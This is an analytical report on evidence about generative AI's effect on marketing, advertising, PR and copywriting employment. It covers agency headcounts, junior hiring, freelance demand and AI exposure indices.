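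The two analyses may disagree partly because they define "junior" differently. Lambert and Schindler used a seniority level that Revelio Labs assigned to each role, whereas the payroll analysis used age. A 24-year-old who joins a start-up as "marketing manager" would count as junior only by age, and a 45-year-old former journalist who takes an entry-level communications job would count as junior only by role. In a field with inflated job titles and many career changers, the two measures could easily give different results. Both analyses also cover all occupations together, so neither shows what happened to junior vacancies in marketing.

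### Interest rates, overhiring and the technology slump

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher rates discourage hiring. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates affect employment in general but do not explain well the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. When they controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their main estimate changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall.

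That control is weaker for marketing than it appears, because it relies on the effects of interest-rate changes before 2020, which worked mainly through construction and manufacturing. It would capture little of the effect of a rate rise that led software start-ups to cut their advertising.

Companies may also have hired too many office workers during the pandemic and then corrected the mistake, but this seems to explain only part of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when lockdowns hit manual and service jobs hardest. This relative employment started to fall well before ChatGPT's release, and by November 2022 it was back to about its 2018–2019 level. It then fell by about another 17 points, although a simple correction should have stopped at that level.

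The early part of that further decline may still have had causes other than AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that, with the fullest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024, and that non-AI factors probably drove the declines before then. This timing is plausible for an AI effect because, although clients on freelance platforms cut back on writing jobs within months, an employer has to reorganise a department before it can do without a junior. The companies in Ramp's data also began to cut their dollar spending on freelance platforms only in 2024.

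The slump in technology hiring appears to explain little of the decline. Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the estimates, and leaving out technology and media firms reduced the main estimate from 19 to 17 points. But an advertising agency that lost its software clients would still be in the sample, because it would not count as a technology firm. The decline in the most exposed fifth was steepest in the West, at about 21%, and was sharper in states where people use Claude more. One would expect both AI and a technology slump to have their largest effects in those states.

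A general reluctance to hire could also produce much of the pattern on its own. Both hiring and departures have slowed across the US economy since 2022, and graduates suffer most because they enter the job market at 22 or later and have no existing job to keep. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. This is a good answer for the economy as a whole, but it doesn't help much with public relations or marketing, where nearly every recruit is a graduate.

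Advertising budgets are the explanation most specific to this field, and the payroll study doesn't address them. A company that cuts its marketing budget can freeze junior recruitment, drop its agency and stop ordering articles without using AI. Comparing occupations within the same company wouldn't remove this effect, because the cut affects the marketing department but not the warehouse. Marketing specialists are in the most exposed fifth and warehouse workers in the least exposed, so the budget cut would appear as a loss in AI-exposed work.

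## What agencies and marketing departments report about cuts and new roles

An executive who leaves a junior post empty presumably knows whether the reason was ChatGPT or a smaller advertising budget, which payroll records can't show. Company statements and workers' accounts are therefore useful for learning how AI displaces work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much work it displaces. A chief executive who has lost a big client may prefer to talk to investors about AI, and a journalist who asks for stories about losing work to AI will hear mostly from people who believe they did.

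### Why the large advertising groups shrank

A few holding companies, including WPP in Britain, Publicis in France and Omnicom in the United States, own most of the world's best-known agencies. Omnicom took over its American rival Interpublic in November 2025. WPP's staff numbers below come from its *Strategy Update and 2025 Preliminary Results* (2026), and the combined numbers for Omnicom and Interpublic come from Campaign Asia's *Omnicom and IPG jointly cut headcount by 8,200 in 2025* (2026).

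| | WPP | Omnicom and Interpublic |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at end of 2024 | 108,044 | 128,200 |
| Staff at end of 2025 | 98,655 | about 120,000 |
| Change | −8.7% | −6.4% |
| Main reasons given | Lost clients, lower client spending, a complicated organisation | Merger, duplicate functions, offshoring, sell-offs |

WPP says it cut staff in response to falling revenue. Its 2025 revenue, excluding what it pays suppliers on clients' behalf, fell 5.4% like-for-like. Its results mention "AI disruption" as something clients have to deal with, not as a reason for WPP to need fewer people. Some staff may also have left because of an order to work in the office at least four days a week. Fortune's *WPP's sweeping restructure could save 500 million* (2026) describes a petition against the order with more than 20,000 signatures.

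WPP's revenue per employee fell from about £102,000 to £98,500, based on average staff numbers for each year. Exchange rates and the sale of the consultancy FGS Global explain a good part of that drop, so the underlying figure may have been roughly flat. It should have risen if AI had let WPP do the same work with fewer people at the same prices. However, AI could have made each person more productive without raising the figure, if clients took the whole gain in lower fees.

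WPP's Hogarth produces advertising content, which is among the work in the group closest to what image generators do. Its revenue grew by a mid-single-digit percentage, better than we would expect if AI were simply replacing this work, while Ogilvy, a traditional creative agency, shrank by a high-single-digit percentage. Hogarth's growth would fit the earlier suggestion that companies buy more versions of an advertisement when each one costs less, but WPP credits it to new business and doesn't say whether Hogarth employed more people.

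WPP's forecasters expected global advertising revenue to grow by 8.8% in 2025, so a general collapse in advertising doesn't explain the group's decline. But advertisers are moving money towards streaming video and retailers' own advertising space, and an agency earns nothing when a client buys that space directly. WPP also blamed lost accounts for much of the fall at its media-buying business, and jobs lost when a client changes agencies may reappear at the new agency.

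Most of Omnicom's planned staff reduction comes from selling businesses. Axios' *Omnicom to lay off 4,000 after IPG deal* (2025) reported about 4,000 layoffs and another 10,000 people affected by sell-offs. Campaign Asia reported a target of about 105,000 employees by mid-2028, 15,000 fewer than at the end of 2025. By September 2026, the company expected to end that year with 15,000 fewer staff, according to Economía Digital's *Omnicom prevé cerrar este año con 15.000 empleados menos* (2026). This appears to be the same reduction, well ahead of schedule.

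If sell-offs account for 10,000 of the 15,000, the merger, offshoring and AI together account for about 5,000, or 4% of the workforce. Those 10,000 employees may have kept their jobs. In some smaller markets, Omnicom is keeping a minority stake in agencies it used to control, so their employees no longer count toward its headcount.

In Omnicom's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive John Wren attributed $1 billion in planned annual labour savings to removing duplicate functions, simplifying the structure, and outsourcing and offshoring. He then added that the company was also testing and using AI everywhere. Decision Marketing's *Omnicom to wield axe again in ‘structural demolition’* gives AI a bigger role, reporting that Wren expected automation to keep eliminating back-office, administrative and "executional" jobs. Executional jobs presumably include some of the drafting and production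 work that generative AI can do.

Economía Digital reports that Omnicom's finance chief told investors the staff changes hadn't affected people who deal directly with clients. This may be true of the cuts he was describing, but not of every cut around the merger. *Omnicom's advertising group the main target of job cuts* (Pash, 2025) reports that the company spent $127.4 million on severance in its advertising group in the first nine months of 2025. BestMediaInfo's *Omnicom to cut 4,000 jobs; 85% of jobs to become client-facing* describes the later cuts as falling largely on back-office staff, along with some executive posts. An agency's back office includes finance and personnel, so even if AI did cause those losses, they wouldn't show that it had replaced copywriters.

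Omnicom is also growing. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Omnicom Q3 2026* (2026) reports 7.2% organic growth in the businesses Omnicom plans to keep. *Same AI, Different Outcomes at the Agency Holding Companies* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's brief compiled with the help of Claude, compares Omnicom with Publicis, WPP, dentsu and Havas. All five use AI in the same parts of their business, but their results differ widely. Two are losing both revenue and staff. Of the three with rising revenue, one has shed thousands of jobs, and another, whose growth is slow, has kept its headcount roughly level. If AI were the main thing determining headcount, it should have changed more similarly across groups with such similar tools.

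AI may still have contributed indirectly to the layoffs. Omnicom's share price fell by about 30% between when it agreed to buy Interpublic and when the deal closed, and Campaign Asia mentions investors' uncertainty about the agency sector. If fear of AI led the two groups to merge, it helped cause the layoffs before AI had taken over the work.

### BlueFocus and Klarna

Some companies have been more direct about using AI to replace marketing work. BlueFocus, one of China's largest marketing companies, told staff in April 2023 that it would stop buying copywriting and design from outside suppliers and use generative AI instead. This is a clear case of task displacement, but even if all staff followed the order, it wouldn't show up in BlueFocus's headcount, because the people losing work were never employees. It wouldn't show up in total revenue either, since most of that comes from placing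 advertisements for clients.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in May 2024 that AI was saving it about $10 million a year in marketing: $6 million on images and $4 million on outside suppliers such as translators and production agencies. Its sales and marketing spending had fallen by 11% in the first quarter, and it credited AI with 37% of that saving. This implies that AI cut the budget by about 4%, much less than the headlines suggested. Klarna was also hoping to list its shares, so it had a reason to look efficient.

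A year later Klarna's chief executive said that focusing on cost had lowered quality in customer service and that the company would recruit people for that work again. His statement doesn't show that Klarna went back to paying photographers or copywriters, though it is sometimes used as evidence that AI marketing failed.

### How hourly fees turn saved time into lower income

A company that makes its own advertisements keeps whatever AI saves, but an agency may not. Many agencies charge by the hour or base a monthly fee on the hours they expect to need, so they bill less when they finish faster.

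Suppose a campaign takes an agency 100 hours. The agency charges $150 an hour and spends $100 an hour on pay and overheads, so the fee is $15,000 and the profit is $5,000. If AI halves the hours and the rates stay the same, the fee falls to $7,500 and the profit to $2,500, before the cost of the AI. If the agency instead agrees a fixed price of $12,000, the client still saves a fifth and the profit, before the same cost, rises to $7,000. But the client may find out how long the work took and ask for a lower price next year.

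This gives agencies a strong reason to charge for something other than time, such as a finished piece, a result or access to software. WPP describes its strategies as "outcome-based" and has launched WPP Open Pro, a self-service version of its AI platform. A self-service product brings in revenue from clients who do some of the work themselves, but also makes it easier for them to manage without the agency's staff.

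Brinsa finds that none of the five groups discloses how it divides AI savings between profit, reinvestment and lower fees, so outsiders can't tell who has gained so far. Omnicom's profit margin has risen, but partly because of savings from the merger. How the groups divide AI savings matters for jobs because only a lower price gives clients a reason to order more. In the earlier example of the 100 articles, total hours of work could recover only if buyers received part of the saving.

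### Why agencies hire fewer beginners

The 4As, the trade body for US advertising agencies, published Daddi's white paper *Redefining Entry-Level Agency Positions* in June 2026. *Redefining Entry-Level Agency Positions* draws on the views of agency chief executives, founders and heads of personnel. The 4As introduces the paper by saying that AI "may not be eliminating agency jobs yet" but is changing whom agencies hire.

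SmartBrief's *Redefining junior level agency positions in the Age of AI*, an article about the paper, reports that total US agency employment has stayed fairly flat, but staff-level jobs are down 10% since 2022. It also reports that the share of workers aged 20 to 24 has dropped from just over 10% to a little over 6% within a few years. The article doesn't give a source for these figures or define "staff-level."

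The two declines could easily be the same event. In a hypothetical workforce of 1,000, the change in age share would mean 40 fewer people in their early twenties. If 400 of the jobs had been staff level, a 10% cut to those jobs would also remove 40. Both declines would appear if agencies mostly stopped replacing beginners and added the same number of more senior people, which would resemble the hiring slowdown in the payroll data.

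Digiday's *'Not hiring' entry-level talent* (2026) quotes the unnamed owner of a performance marketing business, who said at an industry event in September 2026, "We haven't hired college-level grads in some time," and didn't expect to start again. The event was about AI marketing strategies, so attendees were probably more enthusiastic about AI than the industry as a whole.

They explain this in terms of training as much as cost. Junior staff used to write the first draft, and an experienced colleague corrected it. The client's payment for the draft also covered most of the training. Suppose a beginner costs an agency $60,000 a year and bills 1,000 hours of drafting at $80 an hour, bringing in $80,000. If AI cuts the billable drafting to 300 hours, that income falls to $24,000. Unless the beginner finds other work to bill for, the agency has to cover the remaining $36,000 itself, and a competitor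 can then hire the person it trained.

So each agency may sensibly prefer to hire people another agency has trained, and soon there are too few trained people to hire. MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* reports that the white paper warns of a "hollowed-out" middle management for the next decade. It is too early to check that prediction, since someone hired in 2023 would be unlikely to be running a team by 2026.

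Even in the 4As' own account, *Redefining Entry-Level Agency Positions in the Age of AI*, Banderas Coffinet lists hybrid work, mergers, changing expectations and economic pressure alongside AI. Beginners who see senior colleagues only two days a week learn less from them, whether or not anyone uses AI. EMARKETER's *AI cuts into junior advertising jobs, raising long-term talent risks* also cites uncertainty and consolidation as causes. Neither account separates the effect of AI from that of the other causes. The 4As also runs training and internship programmes that benefit from concern about young talent.

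Some beginners are finding work with advertisers instead. 4As' *Does Advertising Still Believe in Its Own Future* reports that advertisers and other non-agency members hired 51.4% of the fellows in one 4As internship programme in 2026, the first time in 53 years that agencies had hired fewer than half. But 4As' *How to Bolster Marketing Talent in the Age of AI* reports that entry-level and associate jobs in companies' own marketing departments fell by 8.6% between 2024 and 2025. The move from agencies to in-house departments therefore can't explain the whole decline.

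In Australia, entry-level jobs made up 1% of vacancies in digital advertising and advertising technology, according to an annual industry review that covered 54 organisations in May (McCleery, 2026, *Agencies react to 1% entry-level hiring*). The sector's overall vacancy rate was 2.4%, so there was roughly one junior vacancy for every 4,000 positions. However, a count in a single month could miss a graduate intake at another time of year, and only 40% of the organisations were recruiting. The regional talent chief at Publicis disputed the picture, citing the group's growth and its hiring of coordinators.

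Some agencies are hiring junior staff instead. Ad Age's *How Agencies Are Reshaping Junior-Level Roles and Training in the AI Era* describes Salt XC, which hired 100 people in two months, most of them at entry level. One growing agency can't offset an industry trend, but it shows that access to AI doesn't force an agency to stop training people.

### New titles, and very few counts

Agencies now have jobs for people who make images and video with AI, review AI drafts for errors and legal problems, or try to get chatbots to mention a client's brand in their answers. The last job is similar to search engine optimisation, which tries to move a website up a page of search results. These are plausible new tasks, and Ad Age reports that AI has opened up some junior positions. However, job titles are much easier to find than figures on how many people hold them.

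WPP has created a team of "Client Solution Architects" but hasn't said how large it is. They combine services from different parts of the group and sell them to clients, which sounds more like a reorganised sales job than work that AI created. In the 4As paper, agencies describe a "horizontal integrator", a junior who can move between strategy, data, creative work and technology. This describes what agencies want in recruits, not necessarily a job they are hiring for.

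Even a reliable count of new job titles could mislead. In February 2026 WPP combined Hogarth with content producers from across the group in a single unit that uses AI. If WPP renamed all the unit's producers "AI producers", a search of job titles would find a large new occupation even though employment hadn't changed. To show that AI created jobs, researchers would need to subtract the old posts that the new ones replaced.

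Some of the new work is unwanted and has no job title. Bradley (2026) reports in *Agencies find AI overuse is leading to brief bloat* that the North American head of the agency M&C Saatchi estimated that clients used AI to write 85% of the briefs they sent her company. Some briefs run to hundreds of pages of jargon with little vision. Clients save time on writing, but several people at the agency have to spend time reading the result. An agency on a fixed fee has to absorb that time, so the extra work may not bring in extra pay.

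### What copywriters told Brian Merchant

The journalist Brian Merchant has collected workers' stories in a series called *AI Killed My Job*. His *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry* (2025) covers 12 copywriters, according to Willison (2025). The details below come from the summary in Chan's *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did* (2025).

These stories describe what clients did after they stopped ordering, which the freelance evidence does not cover. One copywriter's queue of social media posts for small businesses shrank until it was empty. The company that supplied her work had moved clients to fill-in-the-blank templates that generated the text, with a small in-house crew managing the process. It never told the freelancers they had lost their jobs. Another writer lost a contract when the client's chief executive and an associate decided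 to use a custom version of ChatGPT, which she suspects they had trained on her work.

Jacques Reulet II used to train people to do his work, then began training AI to do it at the same company, which laid him off six months after he first wrote to Merchant. A survey taken while he was training the AI could have recorded him as a worker who had gained a new task because of AI, even though the purpose of that task was to eliminate his job.

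Brian Penny, a ghostwriter, interviewed executives for articles published under their names. The interviews seemed the safest part of his work because they gave him material he couldn't find online, but the executives began answering his questions with ChatGPT. His writing income fell from between $40,000 and $50,000 a year to $12,000. He now earns $30,000 a year selling images made with Midjourney.

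A communications worker at a nonprofit still has a job but spends three or four hours a day playing solitaire because he has so little left to do. Every headcount would include him, and his hours and salary would look normal. His case is the clearest example here of task displacement without job loss, though his employer seems unlikely to keep paying him indefinitely to do so little.

Twelve stories can't show how common any of this is. Merchant asked for stories of jobs lost to AI, so a copywriter with more clients than ever had little reason to write in. The writers also can't always know why work stopped. Marcus Wiesner's agency had eight staff and $600,000 in yearly revenue, which fell to under $10,000 in 2025. He served start-ups and small businesses through Fiverr and says they decided that ChatGPT was good enough. But higher interest rates put financial pressure on start-ups in the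 same years, and some of his clients may have gone under or stopped spending. A fall of more than 98% is larger than an ordinary slump would cause, but this is one agency, in a part of the market where clients buy small pieces of writing and can easily do without them.

### Forrester's forecast so far

In 2023 Forrester's *Advertising Agencies In The US Will Automate 7.5% Of Jobs By 2030* predicted that US agencies and related companies would lose 32,000 jobs to automation, which implies a workforce of about 427,000. Generative AI would cause nearly a third of the losses, about 10,000 jobs. Other kinds of automation would cause the rest, so quoting the 7.5% as a forecast about ChatGPT overstates the effect Forrester expected from it by a factor of about three.

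If the losses arrived evenly, about 14,000 jobs would have gone by mid-2026, including perhaps 4,500, or about 1% of the workforce, because of generative AI. Flat total employment neither confirms nor refutes the smaller figure, because a company can automate one job while creating another, and ordinary hiring and firing can easily hide a 1% change. The big groups' announcements don't help much either. Omnicom's *Form 10-K* lists 37,700 employees in the United States at the end of 2025, less than a third of the company's total, and most of the company's planned reductions are sell-offs.

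Forrester did better at predicting who would be affected. It expected agencies to shift from inexpensive juniors working under senior managers to highly paid creative staff with AI assistants. The falling share of workers in their early twenties fits this prediction, although mergers and remote work could also have reduced that share.

Forrester's prediction about writers looks less secure. It put writers and editors among the jobs that generative AI would influence heavily but that would be hard to automate. This may still prove right within agencies, since no published count shows what has happened to their staff writers. But on freelance platforms, writing was among the first work that clients stopped buying, and Forrester's figure of 32,000 would not include those losses.

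## Exposure indices and whether they predicted the changes

Unlike Forrester's forecast of the number of jobs lost, a high score on an exposure index does not show whether employers will need fewer people. Economists, consultants and journalists still use these indices to guess which jobs will shrink. There is now enough evidence to check some of those guesses for communications and marketing work.

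Only the older indices came early enough to be tested as forecasts of what happened to writers in 2023. Two of the best known appeared that March, when clients had only just begun to buy less freelance writing. Microsoft and Anthropic built theirs from people's conversations with chatbots in 2024 and 2025, and those scores may still predict changes over the next few years.

### How four indices score an occupation

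Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, score occupations by how closely the abilities they require relate to language modelling. They use the 52 abilities in O*NET's occupation descriptions, which range from oral expression to arm-hand steadiness. Survey participants had rated how closely each ability relates to ten uses of AI, and Felten and colleagues kept only the ratings for language modelling. An occupation's score is the average of those ratings, with more weight on abilities that matter more in the job. The published scores are scaled so that the average occupation is near zero. Telemarketers scored highest, but the score doesn't distinguish between AI helping telemarketers and replacing them.

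*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated tasks instead. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could halve the time it takes without lowering the quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. The ratings assumed a model that could read only 2,000 words at a time and knew no recent facts, which is much weaker than anything a marketing department would use now.

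Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) built Microsoft's index in *Working with AI* from 200,000 US conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot between January and September 2024. They used GPT-4o to match each conversation to O*NET's list of 332 work activities. An activity counts towards an occupation's score only if it makes up at least 0.05% of use. They multiply the activity's weight in the job by the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the request and the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If an activity makes up 40% of a job, and those two shares are 80% and 60%, it adds 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 0.19, to the score. They calculate one score for what users wanted and another for what the AI did, then average the two.

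Anthropic's observed exposure combines ratings with use. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, count a task only if the 2023 ratings gave it at least 0.5 and it also appeared often enough in work-related Claude traffic. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, give the threshold as 100 observations, or about 0.0025% of traffic. A task that passes scores

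0.5 + 0.5 × (share of its use that is automated)

so purely augmentative use counts half. The occupation's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. The time shares are estimates that Massenkoff and McCrory got from Claude.

### The same job under two indices

A hypothetical press officer illustrates the difference. Suppose Claude's records show enough use for only one of the four tasks below, drafting, and all of that use is augmentative.

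| Task | Share of time | Task rating | Adds to task-rating score | Adds to observed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Media relations | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Planning | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Events | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole job | 100% | | 0.55 | 0.15 |

(The original task ratings give core tasks extra weight instead of using time shares. The example uses time for both scores to keep them comparable.)

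The press officer's observed exposure would double to 0.30 if people handed the drafting over to Claude completely, even if the other tasks didn't change. The task-rating score depends just as heavily on how much credit the researchers give to tasks that need extra software. The press officer would score 0.30 if they gave those tasks no credit and 0.80 if they gave them full credit.

Mouchel and colleagues found that how much credit an index gives to tasks that need extra software matters a great deal for real occupations. They had seven open AI models re-rate nearly 19,000 tasks, and most of the disagreement with the 2023 ratings concerned these tasks. After they adjusted their index to match Claude use, it showed fewer exposed workers than the original when these tasks got half credit, but more when they got none. They argue that researchers cannot determine the right amount of credit from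 data.

### Scores for writers, marketers and designers

The columns below use different scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column. For marketing managers, designers and public relations specialists, the task-rating column shows which fifth of occupations they belonged to in the payroll study.

| Occupation | Abilities (2023) | Task ratings | Copilot use (2024) | Observed exposure (2025) |
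|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | – | 0.78 | 0.454 | – |
| Public relations specialists | 1.518 | highest fifth | 0.365 | – |
| Market research analysts and marketing specialists | 1.356 | 0.786 | 0.350 | 0.648 |
| Marketing managers | – | second-highest fifth | – | – |
| Graphic designers | – | second-highest fifth | – | – |

The writers' task rating comes from *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which applies the same kind of score to the tasks in job advertisements. The three occupations it rates most exposed are all types of writing job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also list public relations specialists and writers among the most exposed occupations on the original ratings. The indices therefore all rate this work as highly exposed. Marketing specialists stand out most on observed exposure, where the average occupation scores only 0.08 (Steele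 and Cruz, 2026, *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*).

The exact numbers are less dependable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), three open models gave one occupation, market research analysts and marketing specialists, task-rating scores of 52.5%, 75.4% and 83.5%. The 31-point gap comes entirely from the choice of model.

Designers are even harder to score. Graphic design gets a zero on the text-only scores in the Upwork study of human capital, but the payroll study places graphic designers in the second-highest fifth for exposure. Tomlinson and colleagues found that image generation was among the activities Copilot did worst in 2024. A low score from that period mostly reflects one chatbot's weak image tools, so it would be a poor guide to designers' prospects in 2026.

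### The claim that 65% of marketing jobs may not survive

In March 2026 the trade magazine Adweek ran a column by Mark Ritson with the headline "65% of Marketing Jobs May Not Survive AI", which Schonauer (2026), in *Inside Advertising*, and others repeated. The number is the 64.8% observed exposure of market research analysts and marketing specialists, which Euronews' *How AI will reshape work* (2026) also reports. The headline presents this measure of task coverage as a share of jobs, although, according to EM Marketing's *What's Left of Marketing After AI?*, Ritson himself noted that it refers to tasks and not people.

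The title claim of State of Brand's *AI Replaces 65% of Marketing Tasks* (2026) is also wrong. A task counts as covered once it makes up one in every 40,000 Claude conversations or API requests, which could happen if one marketer in fifty used Claude for it and the rest worked as before. EMARKETER's *Marketing specialists land in top 10 jobs at risk due to AI* describes 64.8% as "nearly three-quarters" of marketers' tasks and says that AI can handle them. The figure is just under two-thirds, and it measures use that Anthropic has seen. The 2023 ratings of what AI could do give 78.6%.

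The paper's own results suggest a far smaller effect on jobs than the headline, which would mean losing about 612,000 of the 941,700 jobs the occupation had in 2024. Massenkoff and McCrory found that official growth projections are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. At a score of 64.8%, the occupation would grow about 3.9 points less over ten years than one with no exposure, which means roughly 37,000 fewer jobs added. Growth could slow by that much without anyone losing a job.

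### Tasks: good at ruling work out

The 2023 ratings predicted well what people would use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory report that 97% of the tasks observed in four rounds of Claude data had been rated feasible. Their chart presents the same figure as a share of *use*, with 68% of Claude use for tasks rated 1, 29% for tasks rated 0.5, and 3% for tasks rated 0. Under either reading, the ratings did much better than chance. Steele and Cruz put about 44% of tasks below 0.5, so if people had picked tasks at random, only about 56% of their picks would have been rated feasible.

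However, the ratings were much less useful for predicting which feasible tasks people would hand to AI. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of tasks had any observed exposure, or roughly one in seven of those rated feasible. Some of the others may be common in ChatGPT or specialised software, which Claude's records don't include. Still, a marketing director in 2023 could have learned from the ratings that AI wouldn't set up a trade-show stand, but little about whether it would take over product descriptions before media plans.

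Observed exposure can't serve as an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because a task rated 0 scores 0 however often people use Claude for it. Errors in the ratings therefore carry over to the newer index.

There is also some evidence that demand falls for exposed tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, used employees' résumés to find out what companies were building with AI, then measured how closely each application resembled the tasks of each occupation. When a task's exposure at a company was one standard deviation higher, demand for the related skills in that company's job advertisements fell by about 2%. Their data on AI adoption end in 2023, so the result mostly concerns systems older than ChatGPT.

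### Freelance work: right about writing, wrong within it

Data on job posts support the broad ranking in the 2023 exposure indices. The indices put writers near the top, and writing posts fell on every platform where researchers measured them. Liu and colleagues used a published index to sort freelance markets by exposure before comparing them, and posts fell by 22% in the exposed ones.

Within writing, though, the exposure ranking did not predict the changes. Poets, lyricists and creative writers have the highest score of any occupation in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, at 0.839, ahead of technical writers at 0.777. Yet on the platform that Teutloff and colleagues studied, demand for fiction held up while demand for "About Us" pages fell the most. Although a language model can draft a short story very quickly, someone who commissions one presumably cares who wrote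 it, whereas a plumbing firm doesn't mind who wrote its "About Us" page.

Chin and colleagues made a broader comparison, across 63 categories of freelance work. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in the second half of 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2023, and called the result ChatGPT intensity. If people were using ChatGPT instead of freelancers, one would expect categories with high intensity to lose share of posts and those with low intensity to gain it. This happened in 43 categories, compared with about 32 expected by chance. Another 14 categories lost share despite low intensity, and 6 gained share despite high intensity.

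Chin and colleagues measured ChatGPT use at the end of the period, so this is not a forecast, and nobody could have calculated the same number in early 2023. Suppose a software company stopped hiring bloggers in 2023 and has written its posts with ChatGPT ever since. Its conversations in 2025 would help raise the intensity of content writing, which would then appear to predict the fall that the company caused two years earlier.

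Each category's share of posts in early 2023 is used to calculate both its intensity and its later change. This overlap can create a false pattern, but it is harmless here because it would make intensity look like a worse predictor. A category with an unusually high share in early 2023 would appear less intensive and would then tend to lose share as it returned to normal, so it would count as a miss.

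ChatGPT use also failed to predict some of the largest recent changes. In the year to mid-2026, web development's share of Upwork posts fell by almost two percentage points, more than any other category's, although it made up less than 0.5% of the sampled ChatGPT conversations. Web and mobile design's share of posts fell by 0.68 points, and it made up even fewer of the conversations. Clients may well have turned to AI tools that build websites directly, which would not appear in chat records. Customer service made up 6.5% of conversations, but its share of Upwork posts rose slightly.

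### Official projections, and who uses Claude

Massenkoff and McCrory present the link with official projections as some validation of observed exposure, though they call the link slight. They found no such link for the 2023 ratings alone. Because projections are forecasts, the link doesn't show that observed exposure predicted actual changes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its own AI exposure categories, so its forecasters and Anthropic's economists may agree because they have read the same research. Massenkoff and McCrory also point out that past official projections added little predictive value beyond extending earlier trends.

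Part of the link may come from who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations make up only 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer Claude conversations and 52% of business ones. An exposure score based on these conversations partly measures how much each occupation uses Claude. Yin and Ogut correct for this by reweighting conversations to match the workforce. If marketers were 1% of workers but produced 3% of conversations, each of their conversations would count a third as much. This correction shrank the link with official projections by 45%, from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points of growth for each standard deviation of exposure.

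Yin and Ogut then tested exposure against employment, using census survey data from 2015 to 2024. They kept the method fixed and changed only the source of the conversations. With consumer Claude conversations, higher exposure went with lower employment. With business conversations from the same company, higher exposure went with higher employment in every release they could compare. Reweighting reduced the estimate based on Anthropic's data by 93%, leaving it indistinguishable from zero. It reduced the estimate based on Microsoft's Copilot data by 42%, and that estimate remained significant, probably because Copilot's users are more like the workforce as a whole.

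This criticism of Anthropic's published scores may be too harsh. Yin and Ogut describe a measure that multiplies task ratings by each occupation's share of conversations, whereas Anthropic's formula depends only on whether a task has passed the usage threshold. Once it has, more conversations from enthusiastic marketers make no difference. For rarer tasks, however, their enthusiasm determines whether the task passes at all. Marketing professionals were among the heaviest chatbot users in the Danish survey, so this enthusiasm probably explains part of their high score.

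### Unemployment, hiring and pay

Exposure has not predicted unemployment so far. Massenkoff and McCrory compared the quarter of US workers who had the highest observed exposure to the 30% who had none. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates has barely changed since ChatGPT's release. They could have detected a relative rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's rate, but could have missed a smaller one. Unemployment is also a poor measure of what happened to freelance writers, because a copywriter who has lost half her clients still counts as employed.

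There is slightly more evidence of an effect in hiring. The rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations averaged 14% lower than in 2022, with no such fall for older workers. The result is barely significant, but it fits the payroll gap between young and older employees. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart three days after publication because the labels for the exposed and unexposed groups were reversed.

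Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, dispute that AI explains even this much. They calculated each occupational group's risk of unemployment from monthly insurance claims and found that this risk began rising in exposed groups in early 2022, then levelled off after ChatGPT's release. In their statistical model, ChatGPT seems to have a large effect, but it explains almost nothing once they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. They also examined more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and that this gap opened before ChatGPT's release.

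The payroll study, by contrast, found that accounting for interest rates hardly changed its estimate for young workers. The two studies measure different things. Unemployment insurance claims cover people of all ages who lost jobs, and Frank and colleagues could divide them into only 22 broad groups, which put market research analysts with accountants and public relations specialists with actors and athletes. Their graduate data are harder to dismiss because they cover the same kind of people as the payroll result. The early start of the decline is a strong reason to doubt that AI caused all of it. This concern is much weaker for freelance writing, where the affected and unaffected markets followed similar trends until ChatGPT appeared.

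Studies disagree even about whether pay and employment rose or fell in exposed occupations. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, defined exposure as the share of an occupation's tasks that appeared in Claude conversations. They compared exposed occupations with a group of less exposed ones, weighted to match them before ChatGPT. After ChatGPT's release, weekly earnings rose by $89 more in the exposed occupations than in the comparison group, in 2010 prices, while unemployment didn't change. But in April 2024 the government survey changed how it records very high earnings, replacing a fixed cap with the average for the top 3%. Exposed occupations pay more, and their earnings rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025, so the new rule could account for some of the gain.

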